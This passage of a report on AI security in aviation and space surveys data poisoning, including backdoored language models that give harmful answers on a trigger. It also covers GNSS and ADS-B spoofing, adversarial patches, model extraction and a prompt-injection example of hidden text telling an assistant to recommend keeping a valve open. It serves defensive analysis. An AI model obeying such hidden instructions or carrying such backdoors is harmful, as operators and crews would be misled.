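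The fine-tuning used only a small recent part of the archive, and half of that part was poisoned. The researchers describe the poisoned share as only one-thirtieth of the original data (about 24,500 time points, or roughly 60 copies of the trigger), which makes the attack look easier than it was. They also continued training until the model reacted strongly enough, and dropped some triggers that never worked. Someone who could only slip records into an archive would not have this control, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often a real attempt would succeed.

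To test whether an inspector could find the triggers, the researchers published 45 fine-tuned models in a 2025 competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. One model was a control with no backdoor. The 217 teams had to reconstruct each trigger without seeing the poisoned data. Each team's score was its average error as a fraction of the trigger's range, so lower was better.

| Entry | Score | Running time for all 45 models |
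|---|---|---|
| Blank answer (no trigger anywhere) | 0.173 | None |
| Organisers' own method | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| Second place | 0.051 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| First place | 0.044 | 13 hours 7 minutes |

The blank answer scores fairly well because many triggers affect only one of the three channels, but only half of the teams beat it. The winner tried 35 simple shapes on each model and refined the best one, partly by using the model's response to one guess as the next guess. Repeated guesses can converge on the true trigger because a poisoned model responds to it with a copy of it.

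Real inspectors would have a harder job than the teams, who had the clean model for comparison and knew the trigger's length and that the model would repeat it. Kotowski and colleagues say the winning methods would not scale well to triggers of unknown length or to more complicated reactions. They also write that researchers have studied backdoors widely in image classification, but have designed several attacks and few defences for time series such as telemetry.

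Thummala and colleagues report another "poisoning" attack, on a model that predicts changes in a spacecraft's velocity. Their malware raised the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, to between 0.5 and 0.9, and used no false data. The prediction error became enormous, but so did that of the untouched program at a learning rate of 0.5. The attack shows the danger of letting an intruder change training settings, but not how much false data an attacker would need.

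### The 250-document study

For language models, the best evidence on how much poisoned data an attack needs comes from Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption attacks become harder as models grow. The team tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training text.

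They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, and ran every version three times, which made 72 models.

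Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers judged success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the output had clearly degraded.

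The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The effect was about the same across sizes, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model at the standard amount of text and only 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to control about 0.27% of a typical training collection, which is over 1,000 times the share needed for the largest model.

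The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the work of a space or aviation team, which would probably adapt an existing language model to its own procedures. That model could already contain a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. The models still refused when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar phrase, so they would probably have passed an ordinary acceptance test.

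The figure of 250 documents may not apply to larger models or more complex backdoors. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and many current models are far larger. The backdoor was also very simple. It made the model write gibberish, which would be a nuisance in an operations assistant, but users would notice it at once. A more dangerous backdoor would recommend a plausible but harmful command during one kind of fault, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether teaching a model to do this takes more documents.

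The researchers also did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text.

The study also did not include telemetry, images or flight data. Even so, a team that dismisses poisoning because an attacker could reach only a tiny percentage of its data is relying on an assumption that failed for language models.

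### Telling a tampered model by its answers

Someone who uses a language model through a supplier usually cannot inspect its training data or weights. *Fake or Real* (Kaczmarek, Shendy and colleagues, 2025) describes ESA's second competition, which tested whether a tampered model can be detected from its answers alone.

The organisers had language models summarise articles from *The Messenger*, the journal of the European Southern Observatory. Contestants received the summaries in pairs, one written by a properly working model and the other by a maliciously modified model. The score was the share of pairs in which a contestant picked the right summary, so guessing would give about 50%.

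Some fakes were easy to spot. One switched to the subject of dinosaurs, and another contained letters from other alphabets. The organisers supplied two simple baselines. One chose the summary with more English words, and the other chose the summary with more Latin letters. They acknowledged that neither would catch a fluent fake that had changed topic.

The contest ran from June to September 2025 and drew 250 teams in its first 20 days. MCML's *Emil Partow Takes Second Place in ESA Kaggle Competition* (2025) reports that Partow, a junior member of the German research centre, came second, but gives neither his score nor his method. Without scores, the contest offers little evidence of how well anyone can detect such tampering.

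Even a high score would need careful interpretation, because the fakes need not have come from poisoned data. The organisers kept their methods of tampering secret during the contest, but they mention changing a model's weights by hand as one way to produce odd output. Contestants also knew that exactly one summary in each pair was fake, whereas a mission controller gets a single answer, with no genuine version to compare it with and no reason to expect a fake. In ESA's third competition, which was about space debris, teams had to remove poisoning from object-detection models rather than detect fakes, according to EASi, the meeting where the organisers planned to announce the winners in 2026.

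### Checking a sample by hand

One defence is to have someone review a sample of the data. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 training images are poisoned and a reviewer checks 1,000 at random. Each poisoned image has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the probability that all 100 are left out is about 0.99^100, or 37%. The sample therefore has about a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned image.

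But the reviewer also has to recognise a poisoned image when they see one. If they recognise only one in five, the chance of catching any falls to about 18%. For a 95% chance, a reviewer who recognises every poisoned image would need to check about 3,000 images, and one who recognises a fifth of them would need to check nearly 15,000. A reviewer might not recognise any of the poisoned images if the attacker used clean-label poisoning.

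If an attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned records, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, spot checks are less likely to find them in a larger dataset. If 100 images in a million are poisoned, a random check of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including at least one.

### Hashes and provenance records

Hashes can reveal changes to data in storage. Suppose an operator receives a telemetry file on 1 March, computes its hash and keeps the hash on a separate computer. An intruder edits the file in April. When the training team computes the hash again in June, the two values differ, so the team knows the file has changed. If the intruder had edited the file in February, before it arrived, the operator would have computed the hash from false data and the values would match in June.

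Computing each file's hash closer to the sensor shortens the period in which changes go unseen, but it does not detect a false signal that the sensor received. The team has to store the hashes separately from the data, because an intruder who can edit both can replace a file's hash to match the altered file. The team also has to hash the labels, because an attacker can poison a dataset by changing only them.

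Legitimate corrections change the data's hash just as tampering does, so teams also need a provenance record of where each item came from and who changed it, when and why. This record cannot prove that an item is true, because if a trusted engineer enters false readings, it will only show who entered them.

Provenance records are most useful once someone has found a problem. If a reviewer finds one poisoned image and the record shows which contractor labelled it, the team can withdraw and examine all of that contractor's work. A 63% chance that a review sample includes at least one poisoned image is then much more useful, because finding one can lead the team to the other 99. An attacker can make this less effective by spreading the poisoned images across several accounts or suppliers.

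### Filtering and robust training

The Aerospace Corporation warns that poisoned models are very difficult to fix and advises developers to catch bad data before training. It recommends checking that values are valid, looking for statistical oddities, reviewing data by hand and repeating the same tests on the model over time.

These measures work best against clumsy attacks. A filter for unreadable text would probably have removed many of the documents in the 250-document study, since each contained hundreds of random tokens. The telemetry triggers would be harder to filter because their values were comparable to the normal signal. Kotowski and colleagues say that simple statistics and anomaly detection usually do not reveal them, and that performance figures barely change. Souly and colleagues cite work on language models that learned a chosen response to a prompt even though neither the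 prompt nor the response appeared in the training text, so a filter that searched for the response would find nothing.

Robust training is designed to limit the effect of bad records that get into the training data. One such method, TRIM, is for regression, in which a model predicts a number. The developer estimates how many records are sound and fits the model to a subset of that size. The algorithm then selects the same number of records, choosing those with the smallest errors, refits the model to them, and repeats until the selection stops changing.

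Suppose a very simple model predicts engine wear by averaging ten records. Eight clean records have a value of 10 and two poisoned ones have a value of 0, so the average is 8. The clean records differ from that average by 2 and the poisoned ones by 8. TRIM drops the two records with the largest errors and averages the rest, which gives the correct value of 10. If clean records normally varied between 9 and 11, an attacker could use 9 instead of 0 and probably avoid removal, but this would lower the average only to about 9.8, so TRIM limits the damage even from poisoned records it fails to remove.

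TRIM may discard rare but valid records, which may be the most important ones in safety work. For example, the record of an engine that really did wear out unusually fast also looks like an error. TRIM is even less effective against backdoors, because a large neural network can learn the trigger examples so well that its error on them is small, and TRIM keeps the records with small errors.

### Retraining under supervision

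In supervised retraining, new operational data stays in a separate store until people have examined it and approved a new version of the model. This prevents the unreviewed changes that continuous learning allows, but the model adapts more slowly. The delay may matter most when a spacecraft enters a new phase of its mission and needs an updated model.

The review should compare the new model with the previous one on both old test data and unusual inputs. Kotowski and colleagues designed their competition to resemble this situation, in which an inspector has a trusted older model and an updated one that may contain a backdoor. The winning program took about 17 minutes per model on average, short enough to fit easily into a review before release. The program would cover only the kind of backdoor used in the contest, so the team would still need to know who supplied the new data and whether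 an engineer can explain the patterns in it.

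## Spoofed sensors and adversarial inputs

An attacker who cannot reach the training data or the model may still be able to mislead it through its sensors, by sending false signals or changing what a camera sees.

### Jamming, spoofing, adversarial examples and faults

Suppose a small aircraft lands with the help of a satellite navigation receiver and a camera whose images go to a neural network that detects the runway. The receiver uses signals from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and Europe's Galileo.

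Jamming drowns out satellite signals with radio noise, so the receiver stops giving a position, while spoofing uses counterfeit satellite signals to make the receiver calculate a wrong one. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, considers spoofing the greater safety risk because crews usually notice jamming at once when systems fail, whereas spoofing can put a false position on the display without any warning (*Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment*, 2026).

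An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. For instance, an attacker might lay a printed pattern beside a runway that makes a vision model miss the runway. The camera works properly and captures the scene accurately, including the pattern, so the mistake comes from what the model learned.

CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), guidance from the association of air traffic service providers, distinguishes deliberate interference from interference with natural causes, such as solar activity, or accidental ones, such as malfunctioning equipment. A pilot who loses GPS may be unable to tell which kind of cause is responsible.

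The right control depends on the cause. Even a perfect runway network will produce wrong results from a false position that looks valid, so improving the network does not protect against position spoofing. Verifying that an image came from the aircraft's own camera does not protect against the printed pattern, because the image is genuine.

### Satellite navigation, position broadcasts and instrument landing

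A navigation satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time it sent the signal. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to find its distance from the satellite, and combines distances from at least four satellites to work out its position and the exact time. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so tiny timing errors produce large position errors. A spoofer transmits imitation signals with the timing a receiver would observe at a different location.

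The real signals are very weak when they arrive, so a fake signal need not be powerful. *Firefly* (Salkield, Köhler and colleagues, 2023), a study from Oxford University and the Swiss defence research centre armasuisse, cites work showing that cheap radio hardware and free software are enough to spoof nearly any civilian receiver.

ADS-B broadcasts carry no proof of who sent them, so an attacker can invent aircraft, hide real ones or take over the track of a particular flight. Legitimate aircraft can also broadcast false positions to everyone nearby, because most get their position from a satellite navigation receiver, which an attacker can spoof.

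In an instrument landing system (ILS), transmitters near the runway send overlapping beams on either side of the correct approach path. The aircraft's receiver compares the beams, and when they are equally strong, the aircraft is on the path. The receiver cannot check who sent the beams, so a false signal that changed the balance could shift the path shown to the pilot. Salkield and colleagues report that researchers have studied this attack too.

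Several AI functions depend on these signals. Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility*, write that most electric air taxis rely heavily on satellite navigation and that their automated systems use ADS-B to avoid other traffic. The ADS-B and FLARM inputs to Daedalean's traffic detector both normally carry positions from satellite receivers, so one spoofer could corrupt both and leave the camera as the only independent source.

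Spoofing also affects older safety systems. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. If that position is false, the system can issue a pull-up warning over flat land or fail to issue one near a mountain. IATA also lists the loss of runway overrun warnings as a possible consequence of interference.

### How often aircraft meet interference

IATA collects flight data from over 300 operators and counts how often aircraft lose their GPS signal.

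| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The rate doubled between 2021 and 2024 and then barely rose, although late reports could still raise the 2025 figure. Agence Europe's *EASA and IATA publish comprehensive plan to mitigate risk of interference* gives an increase of 220% over the same three years, also from IATA data, but for the number of incidents. That number grows when the data covers more flights, so the rate is a better guide to the risk on any one flight.

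These figures do not measure spoofing well, because a spoofed receiver may keep reporting a position and so record no loss. In February 2026, IATA was still developing a measure of spoofing for this dataset. It relies instead on incident reports of spoofing, which rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, while reports of jamming rose by 67% (IATA, 2026).

Reports capture only a small part of the interference. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) counts 25,756 reports of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing from January 2023 to September 2024, or 0.77 reports of interference per 1,000 flights. The rate of recorded signal losses in those years was 50 to 70 times higher. Some losses were probably too brief to report, but the gap is wide enough that part of the 193% increase could come from crews learning to recognise and report spoofing.

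Interference is also concentrated in certain regions, so global averages understate it there. Sweden and five neighbouring countries told the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency, that Russian interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. In April it affected 27.4% of flights in the region, according to TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace* (2025). GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* reports that the share exceeded 40% in some areas.

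In November 2026 GPS interference affected aircraft over the Netherlands, where it is less common. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that seven aircraft bound for Amsterdam had navigation problems during a disruption of about 20 minutes. Estimates of the total range from about 50 to about 80 aircraft, depending on who analysed the tracking data. Dutch air traffic controllers thought jamming was the likely cause. One analysis placed the source at sea, but nobody has established who was responsible.

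Most of these events were probably not attacks on the aircraft concerned. CANSO writes that civil operators are not direct targets but are affected when they fly over or near conflict zones, and IATA calls military forces the largest source of deliberate, serious interference. The figures therefore show how often crews and software have to cope with bad signals, but are little guide to how often anyone will try to deceive a particular aircraft. An attacker who did target one could choose a worse moment, such as the final approach in cloud.

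EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that the interference will continue. Its first aim is to contain the threat for at least three years while manufacturers develop more resilient equipment. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration does not continuously monitor for jamming that threatens aviation communications, according to a Government Accountability Office finding reported in Ryan's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (2026).

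### A false drift that a filter accepts

Navigation software usually rejects positions that jump implausibly, but a patient spoofer can avoid this check. For example, a deliberately simple filter might receive a satellite position, or fix, every second and reject any fix more than 30 metres from the aircraft's predicted position. It fully adopts each fix it accepts and bases the next prediction on it.

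The filter would reject a fix that suddenly moved the position by a kilometre, but a spoofer can avoid rejection by adding the error gradually. If the spoofer adds 2 metres of error each second, every false fix is only 2 metres from the prediction, because the prediction starts from the previous false fix. After ten minutes, the filter has accepted every fix and the position is wrong by 1,200 metres.

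An inertial unit can expose a spoofed satellite position. It measures acceleration and rotation to track the aircraft's movement from a known starting point, so a false radio signal cannot directly affect it. However, its own small errors accumulate. A unit that drifts by one nautical mile (1,852 metres) per hour will be about 309 metres off after ten minutes. If spoofing has shifted the satellite position by 1,200 metres by then, the two positions will be at least 891 metres apart, even if both errors are in the same direction. Drift alone cannot explain a gap that large, so the software could warn the crew.

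Comparing satellite and inertial positions reveals spoofing only if the inertial position is calculated independently. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe how air taxis combine satellite and inertial data with Kalman filtering, which weights each source by its expected error. If satellite fixes continually correct the inertial position, a slow false drift in the fixes pulls it along, and the gap between the two stays small. The aircraft therefore needs to keep a separate inertial position that satellite fixes never correct.

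A slower attack could still succeed. Suppose the software raises an alarm when the gap exceeds 30 metres plus the expected inertial drift, which makes the limit 339 metres after ten minutes. A spoofer who adds half a metre per second would create a 300-metre error by then, and if the inertial unit were accurate on that flight, no alarm would sound. That error matters little at cruising height but is far too large for landing on a runway 45 metres wide.

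The comparison also becomes less reliable over time. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. After half an hour, the inertial unit in this example could be 926 metres off.

### False fires in NASA's data

The Firefly study examined what false signals could do to Earth observation. NASA's Terra and Aqua satellites carry an instrument called MODIS, which measures visible and infrared light from the Earth. A NASA service, FIRMS, uses the infrared readings to map active fires for emergency services and other users in more than 160 countries. The satellites broadcast their data unencrypted so that scientists can set up their own receivers, and the data carries no proof of origin. Someone near a ground station could therefore try to override the satellite's signal with a stronger, false one.

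Salkield and colleagues built a laboratory copy of the software that NASA uses to decode MODIS data and detect fires. They downloaded archived data from real fires in California in 2015, altered the infrared readings and ran the result through the software, without transmitting anything.

They added fires that had never existed. The software locates each reading by matching the visible-light image with a map of the terrain, so the simplest approach was to change only the infrared part of a genuine image. Each false fire also had to pass the detector's checks, such as being hotter than its surroundings and not being in water.

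Hiding fires was easier. When the researchers evened out the infrared readings, the software marked no fires in the image. They think an attacker could do this in real time because it does not require working out locations. They also found that the software could handle data packets of only two lengths. A packet of any other length crashed it and lost the data it was processing, so an attacker could keep the service down by repeatedly sending bad packets.

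The fire detector attacked in Firefly is a set of fixed checks rather than a learned model, and the false data reached the software as a file. Weber and Franke therefore overstate the case when they cite Firefly as an attack already demonstrated on AI in space. But a learned detector would probably have made the same errors, because the altered data showed hot ground in otherwise normal surroundings, which a detector should classify as fire.

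The cost of a real attack is less certain than its effect. Salkield and colleagues estimate that the radio equipment would cost under $1,000, but they did not test a transmitter against a real dish. Several of the same researchers warn in *Satellite Spoofing from A to Z* (Salkield, Szakály and colleagues) that results from satellite navigation, where cheap equipment is enough, do not carry over well to other satellite systems.

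False readings could also mislead a model that monitors a spacecraft's telemetry. According to Weber and Franke, operators could then miss a critical fault, or someone could trigger spacecraft controls unnecessarily. They consider the likely sources to be outsiders, such as hackers, states, criminals or competitors.

### Small changes that mislead a model

An attacker who wants an adversarial example looks for a small change to the input that causes a large error. Researchers usually write this as:

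Choose δ to maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, such as an image, and y is the correct answer. The model is f, L measures its error, and δ is the change to each pixel. The largest change to any pixel is ‖δ‖∞, so the condition limits each pixel's change to at most ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, each pixel can change by about 3% of the range, which people often do not notice.

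Such small changes can matter because an image has many pixels. Suppose a simple model multiplies the brightness of each of an image's 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. It adds up the results and reports an aircraft if the total is above zero. For one image the total is 2. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and brightens the rest by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by 0.0003, so together they lower it by 3, to −1, and the model no longer reports the aircraft.

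Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel out. Neural networks are more complicated than this model, but attackers can use the same idea by calculating how the error responds to each pixel and adjusting the pixels in many small steps.

Thummala and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can directly calculate the best changes to an input. In a black-box attack, they can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a transfer attack, they prepare the input on another model, perhaps their own copy of the target, and rely on the two models making similar mistakes. Thummala and colleagues add that an attacker who can already command a spacecraft has little reason to use such subtle methods. Adversarial examples are therefore most relevant to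 attackers who can influence only what the sensors pick up.

### Patterns on runways, aircraft and satellites

An attacker outside the aircraft cannot adjust each pixel of an image, but can change the scene. A physical attack usually uses a patch, a printed or painted pattern that can completely change a small area of the image. The patch's size, rather than ε, then limits the attack. The patch also has to work at different distances and angles and in different light, so the attacker looks for a pattern that raises the model's average error over many simulated views.

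Resolution limits these attacks. A pattern 10 pixels across must be 100 metres wide if each pixel of a satellite image covers 10 metres of ground, but only 3 metres wide if each pixel covers 30 centimetres. Ghazanfari and colleagues' list of threats to cameras includes patches that hide aircraft. But at 2 miles, a Cessna's 11-metre wingspan would cover only about a dozen pixels in a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view. A detailed pattern on the wings would blur at that distance and could work only at closer range, where the crew or the detector has less time to react.

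A landing system can be dangerous even if it detects the runway. Suppose the software estimates distance from the runway's apparent width, and its camera shows a 45-metre-wide runway as 30 pixels wide from 3,000 metres away. If a pattern made the model place the edges 3 pixels too far apart, the software would calculate a distance of about 2,730 metres. On a normal three-degree approach, that 270-metre error corresponds to about 14 metres of height.

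An attacker can mislead some landing aids without an adversarial pattern. Daedalean's guidance can recognise a painted "H" or a printed symbol, and anyone could place a genuine-looking copy in a field. The model would identify the symbol correctly, so this would be spoofing, and better training would not prevent it. Thummala and colleagues describe a related risk for rockets that land on ships, where an attacker could alter the visual markers on the deck.

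A spacecraft may use camera images to estimate another's pose (its position and orientation) before docking or repair. Thummala and colleagues cite a study that attacked and defended a pose-estimation algorithm using a set of space images, but they criticise it because the test was digital and did not include a spacecraft's flight software. They make the same criticism of work on adversarial patches for aerial imagery. They ran their own attacks in a simulation of a spacecraft that used NASA's flight software. None of these studies gives a sound basis for estimating how often such attacks would succeed in flight.

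Weber and Franke see compromised insiders as the likely source of most adversarial examples because these usually require access to mission data. For satellite and surveillance images, they also name hackers and state-sponsored actors.

### Attacks on image resizing

An image-scaling attack exploits the preprocessing code instead of the model. Many image models accept only small pictures, so this code first shrinks the camera's image. For example, it might reduce an image from 2,240 × 2,240 pixels to 224 × 224 by keeping one pixel from each block of 100. An attacker who can edit the file changes only the 1% of pixels that the code will keep. A person viewing the full image sees the original scene with some faint specks, while the model receives a completely different picture.

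The attack is digital, since an attacker cannot control individual pixels by painting the ground. The attacker has to alter the image between the camera and the preprocessing code, for example in an archive, and must know how the code resizes images but does not need to know anything about the model. Developers can prevent this version by averaging all 100 pixels in each block, so that changing one pixel from black to white moves the average by only 1% of the range. Reviewers can also look at the reduced image that the model receives.

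### Instructions hidden in text

Prompt injection is the equivalent attack on operations assistants that use language models. The assistant receives an operator's question along with documents such as fault reports and manuals, all as text. An attacker can hide an instruction in one of these documents, and the model may follow it because it has no reliable way to separate instructions from information. For example, a supplier's report on a valve could include an instruction for any AI system to recommend keeping the valve open, written in white letters on a white page.

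Weber and Franke associate this risk with hackers, organised crime, terrorists and competitors. Insiders also pose a risk, since many employees can write reports that the assistant later reads. Filters can remove known phrases, but an attacker can reword them. A more dependable control is to stop the assistant from sending commands and to show operators the source of each recommendation so they can check it. Operators may still miss an error if the recommendation is plausible and they are short of time.

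### Signal authentication

A satellite can attach to its messages a cryptographic code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and receivers can check the code before they use the data. The data can stay open to everyone, so NASA could authenticate a broadcast like MODIS's without shutting out scientists. Galileo already broadcasts authentication data on a civil signal, but this protects only receivers built to check it.

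Authentication lets a receiver reject forged satellite signals. This may leave it with no position, but a crew that knows its position is missing is usually safer than one that trusts a wrong position. Authentication does not prevent jamming, and it does not stop all spoofing. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them after a delay. The codes remain valid, but the receiver calculates distance from arrival time, so its position is wrong.

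Keys can also leak. Salkield and colleagues report that the keys for a South Korean weather satellite, GEO-KOMPSAT-2A, appeared on the website of the country's meteorological agency. An older Korean satellite, COMS-1, used encryption so weak that people extracted customers' keys from its data.

The greatest obstacle to authentication is the equipment already in use. Satellites can work for decades, and operators cannot add authentication to most of them after launch. Even JPSS-2, an American weather satellite launched in 2022, has no authenticated downlink. Adding authentication to ADS-B would mean changing equipment on aircraft and on the ground worldwide.

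### Independent sensors

The seven aircraft with navigation problems near Amsterdam all landed safely because they had other ways to navigate. The disruption affected satellite-based approaches, but UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) notes that affected aircraft can switch to other approaches, such as ILS. IATA advises crews to check their position against ground radio beacons, inertial units, the view outside and information from air traffic controllers.

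The backups to satellite navigation also need protection. An attacker can forge an ILS signal, but to deceive both systems they would have to make the false signals agree. EASA and EUROCONTROL report that very severe interference has even disrupted the inspection flights that check ground beacons. They also plan to revise European rules that will restrict conventional navigation from 2030, because those restrictions could leave crews with fewer alternatives.

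Pilots may soon get a separate warning of GPS jamming and spoofing. Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026) describes JASPER, a detector that the German avionics company f.u.n.k.e. AVIONICS and the German Aerospace Center are developing with ESA's support, first for the Airbus A320. It would display the warning on the crew's electronic flight bag, usually a tablet, but would not restore the correct position. Ghazanfari and colleagues also list malware and untrusted networks among the risks to flight bags, so crews could not treat the absence of a warning as proof that the signal was sound.

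Independent sensors also help against adversarial examples. A printed pattern that hides an aircraft from a camera does not normally hide it from a laser scanner or radar. The software still needs a rule for handling disagreements between sensors. If it reports an aircraft whenever any sensor detects one, it will miss fewer aircraft but raise more false alarms, and an attacker can cause a false alarm by spoofing only one sensor.

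### Comparing stations on the ground

A single forged signal is unlikely to deceive ground stations that are far apart. Terra and Aqua data reaches 168 stations besides NASA's own. If two stations receive the same pass, operators can compare the readings, so an attacker has to deceive both in the same way to avoid detection. If the two disagree, operators know only that something is wrong, but with three stations they can usually identify the odd one out. The comparison takes time, and it fails if the data was already false when it left the spacecraft, because all the stations would then agree.

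Stations can also compare arrival times. Suppose an ADS-B message gives a position 10 kilometres from one station and 40 kilometres from another. It should reach the more distant station about 100 microseconds later. If it reaches both at once, the sender is equally far from each and the reported position is false. The same check exposes a genuine aircraft whose satellite receiver is reporting the wrong position. It requires accurate clocks and several stations within range, so it is difficult to use over oceans.

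Operators can compare the signal's timing with the timing expected from the satellite's predicted orbit. Salkield and colleagues note that an attacker could imitate the expected delays, though this becomes much more expensive as the stations measure time more precisely.

A station can also try to recognise the transmitter itself. *Sticky Fingers* (2024) explains that small differences between electronic parts leave traces in a radio signal, even when two transmitters have the same design. A model can learn these traces as a fingerprint, but attackers can then target that model. *SATversary* (2025) presents a poisoning attack in which an attacker adds their own transmitter's fingerprint to the stored reference data, so that the station continues to accept their messages. The same study found that a model trained to improve spoofing attacks could also detect them, even from transmitters absent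 from its training data.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers usually create the correctly labelled attack examples as training proceeds:

Choose θ to minimise the average, over all training examples, of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

For each example, the inner step searches for the most damaging change within the limit. The outer step adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error on that altered example. If the search takes ten steps, each about as long as an ordinary training step, training takes roughly eleven times as long.

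Adversarial training protects a model best against the kinds of change it was trained on. A model trained on faint changes to every pixel may still fail against a bright patch in one corner. The training also often makes a model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, because the model learns to ignore useful patterns that are easy to manipulate. This is a particular problem in orbit. Thummala and colleagues warn that the small models that fit on spacecraft computers may be less robust to begin with.

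Test results can also mislead engineers, because a weak search for attacks may miss one that a better search would find. This is equally a problem for regulators, who would want to know a model's worst-case behaviour before certifying it.

Other defences target patches specifically. Ghazanfari and colleagues list PatchCleanser, which covers different parts of an image in turn and checks whether the model's output changes. If a patch caused an error, covering it should restore the correct output. The method runs the model many times on each image, which may be too slow for a traffic detector, and it assumes that the patch is no larger than a set size.

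## Model extraction

Model extraction means reconstructing a model, exactly or approximately, from its outputs or from physical traces of its computation. A copy saves the attacker the cost of training a model and lets them practise attacks before trying them on the original.

### Extraction, file theft and leaks of training data

In model extraction, an attacker sends inputs to a model, records the answers and works backwards from them, without ever seeing the file of weights. The attacker might be a paying customer, so defending the supplier's server against break-ins does not stop them.

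Two related attacks use similar queries to learn about the training data. In model inversion, the attacker searches for inputs that the model scores highly for a given answer, which can reveal what the training examples for that answer looked like. For a model that monitors engines, the result might resemble the readings that precede a bearing failure. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training set. A rival with a recording of a battery fault might test whether a satellite operator's model was trained on it. A positive result would suggest that the fault occurred on one of that operator's satellites.

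A copy can be as accurate as the original without giving the same answers. If two models judge the same 100 engines and each gets 90 right, but they make their mistakes on different engines, they disagree about 20. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) therefore measures how often the copy and the original agree. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues note in it that a copy could even be more accurate than the original and still match it poorly. A competitor building a rival product mainly wants accuracy, while an attacker who plans to fool the original needs a copy that makes the same mistakes.

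### An attack with three queries

Consider a maintenance model that gives the probability p that an engine needs inspection. It uses two readings, x₁ for vibration and x₂ for oil pressure, on a scale where 0 is normal and 1 is well above normal. It is a logistic model, which means that:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

The attacker does not know the weights w₁ and w₂ or the constant b, called the bias. But they can convert each probability into its log-odds, which turns the formula into a simple sum:

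ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Three queries are then enough to find all three unknowns.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ − 1 = 1, so w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.018 | −4 | w₂ − 1 = −4, so w₂ = −3 |

The attacker can check the copy with a fourth query, (1, 1). The copy predicts log-odds of 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, or a probability of 0.119, and the real model should return the same probability.

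Copying a logistic model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries, however much data its owner used to train it. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy such models, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. A filter for implausible readings would not prevent the attack, because the queries can be real readings. In the engine example, readings from any three real engines would be enough, as long as the three points do not lie on a straight line.

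Tramèr and colleagues also copied decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of questions. They used the answer and score to identify each end point of the tree, then changed one input value at a time to see when the end point changed. The attack usually needed fewer queries when the service accepted inputs with missing values. For the largest tree, the number fell from 101,057 to 29,609. An aircraft maintenance service may have to accept such inputs because sensors fail.

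### Why deep networks take more queries

A deep network has far more weights than a logistic model and combines them in layers, so the attacker cannot solve for them one by one. The attacker instead trains a copy to reproduce the network's recorded answers. The copy may fit those answers but differ from the original on other inputs, and more queries reduce that risk. Tramèr and colleagues tested this method on a small network with 2,225 weights and biases.

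| Queries | Agreement on test data | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

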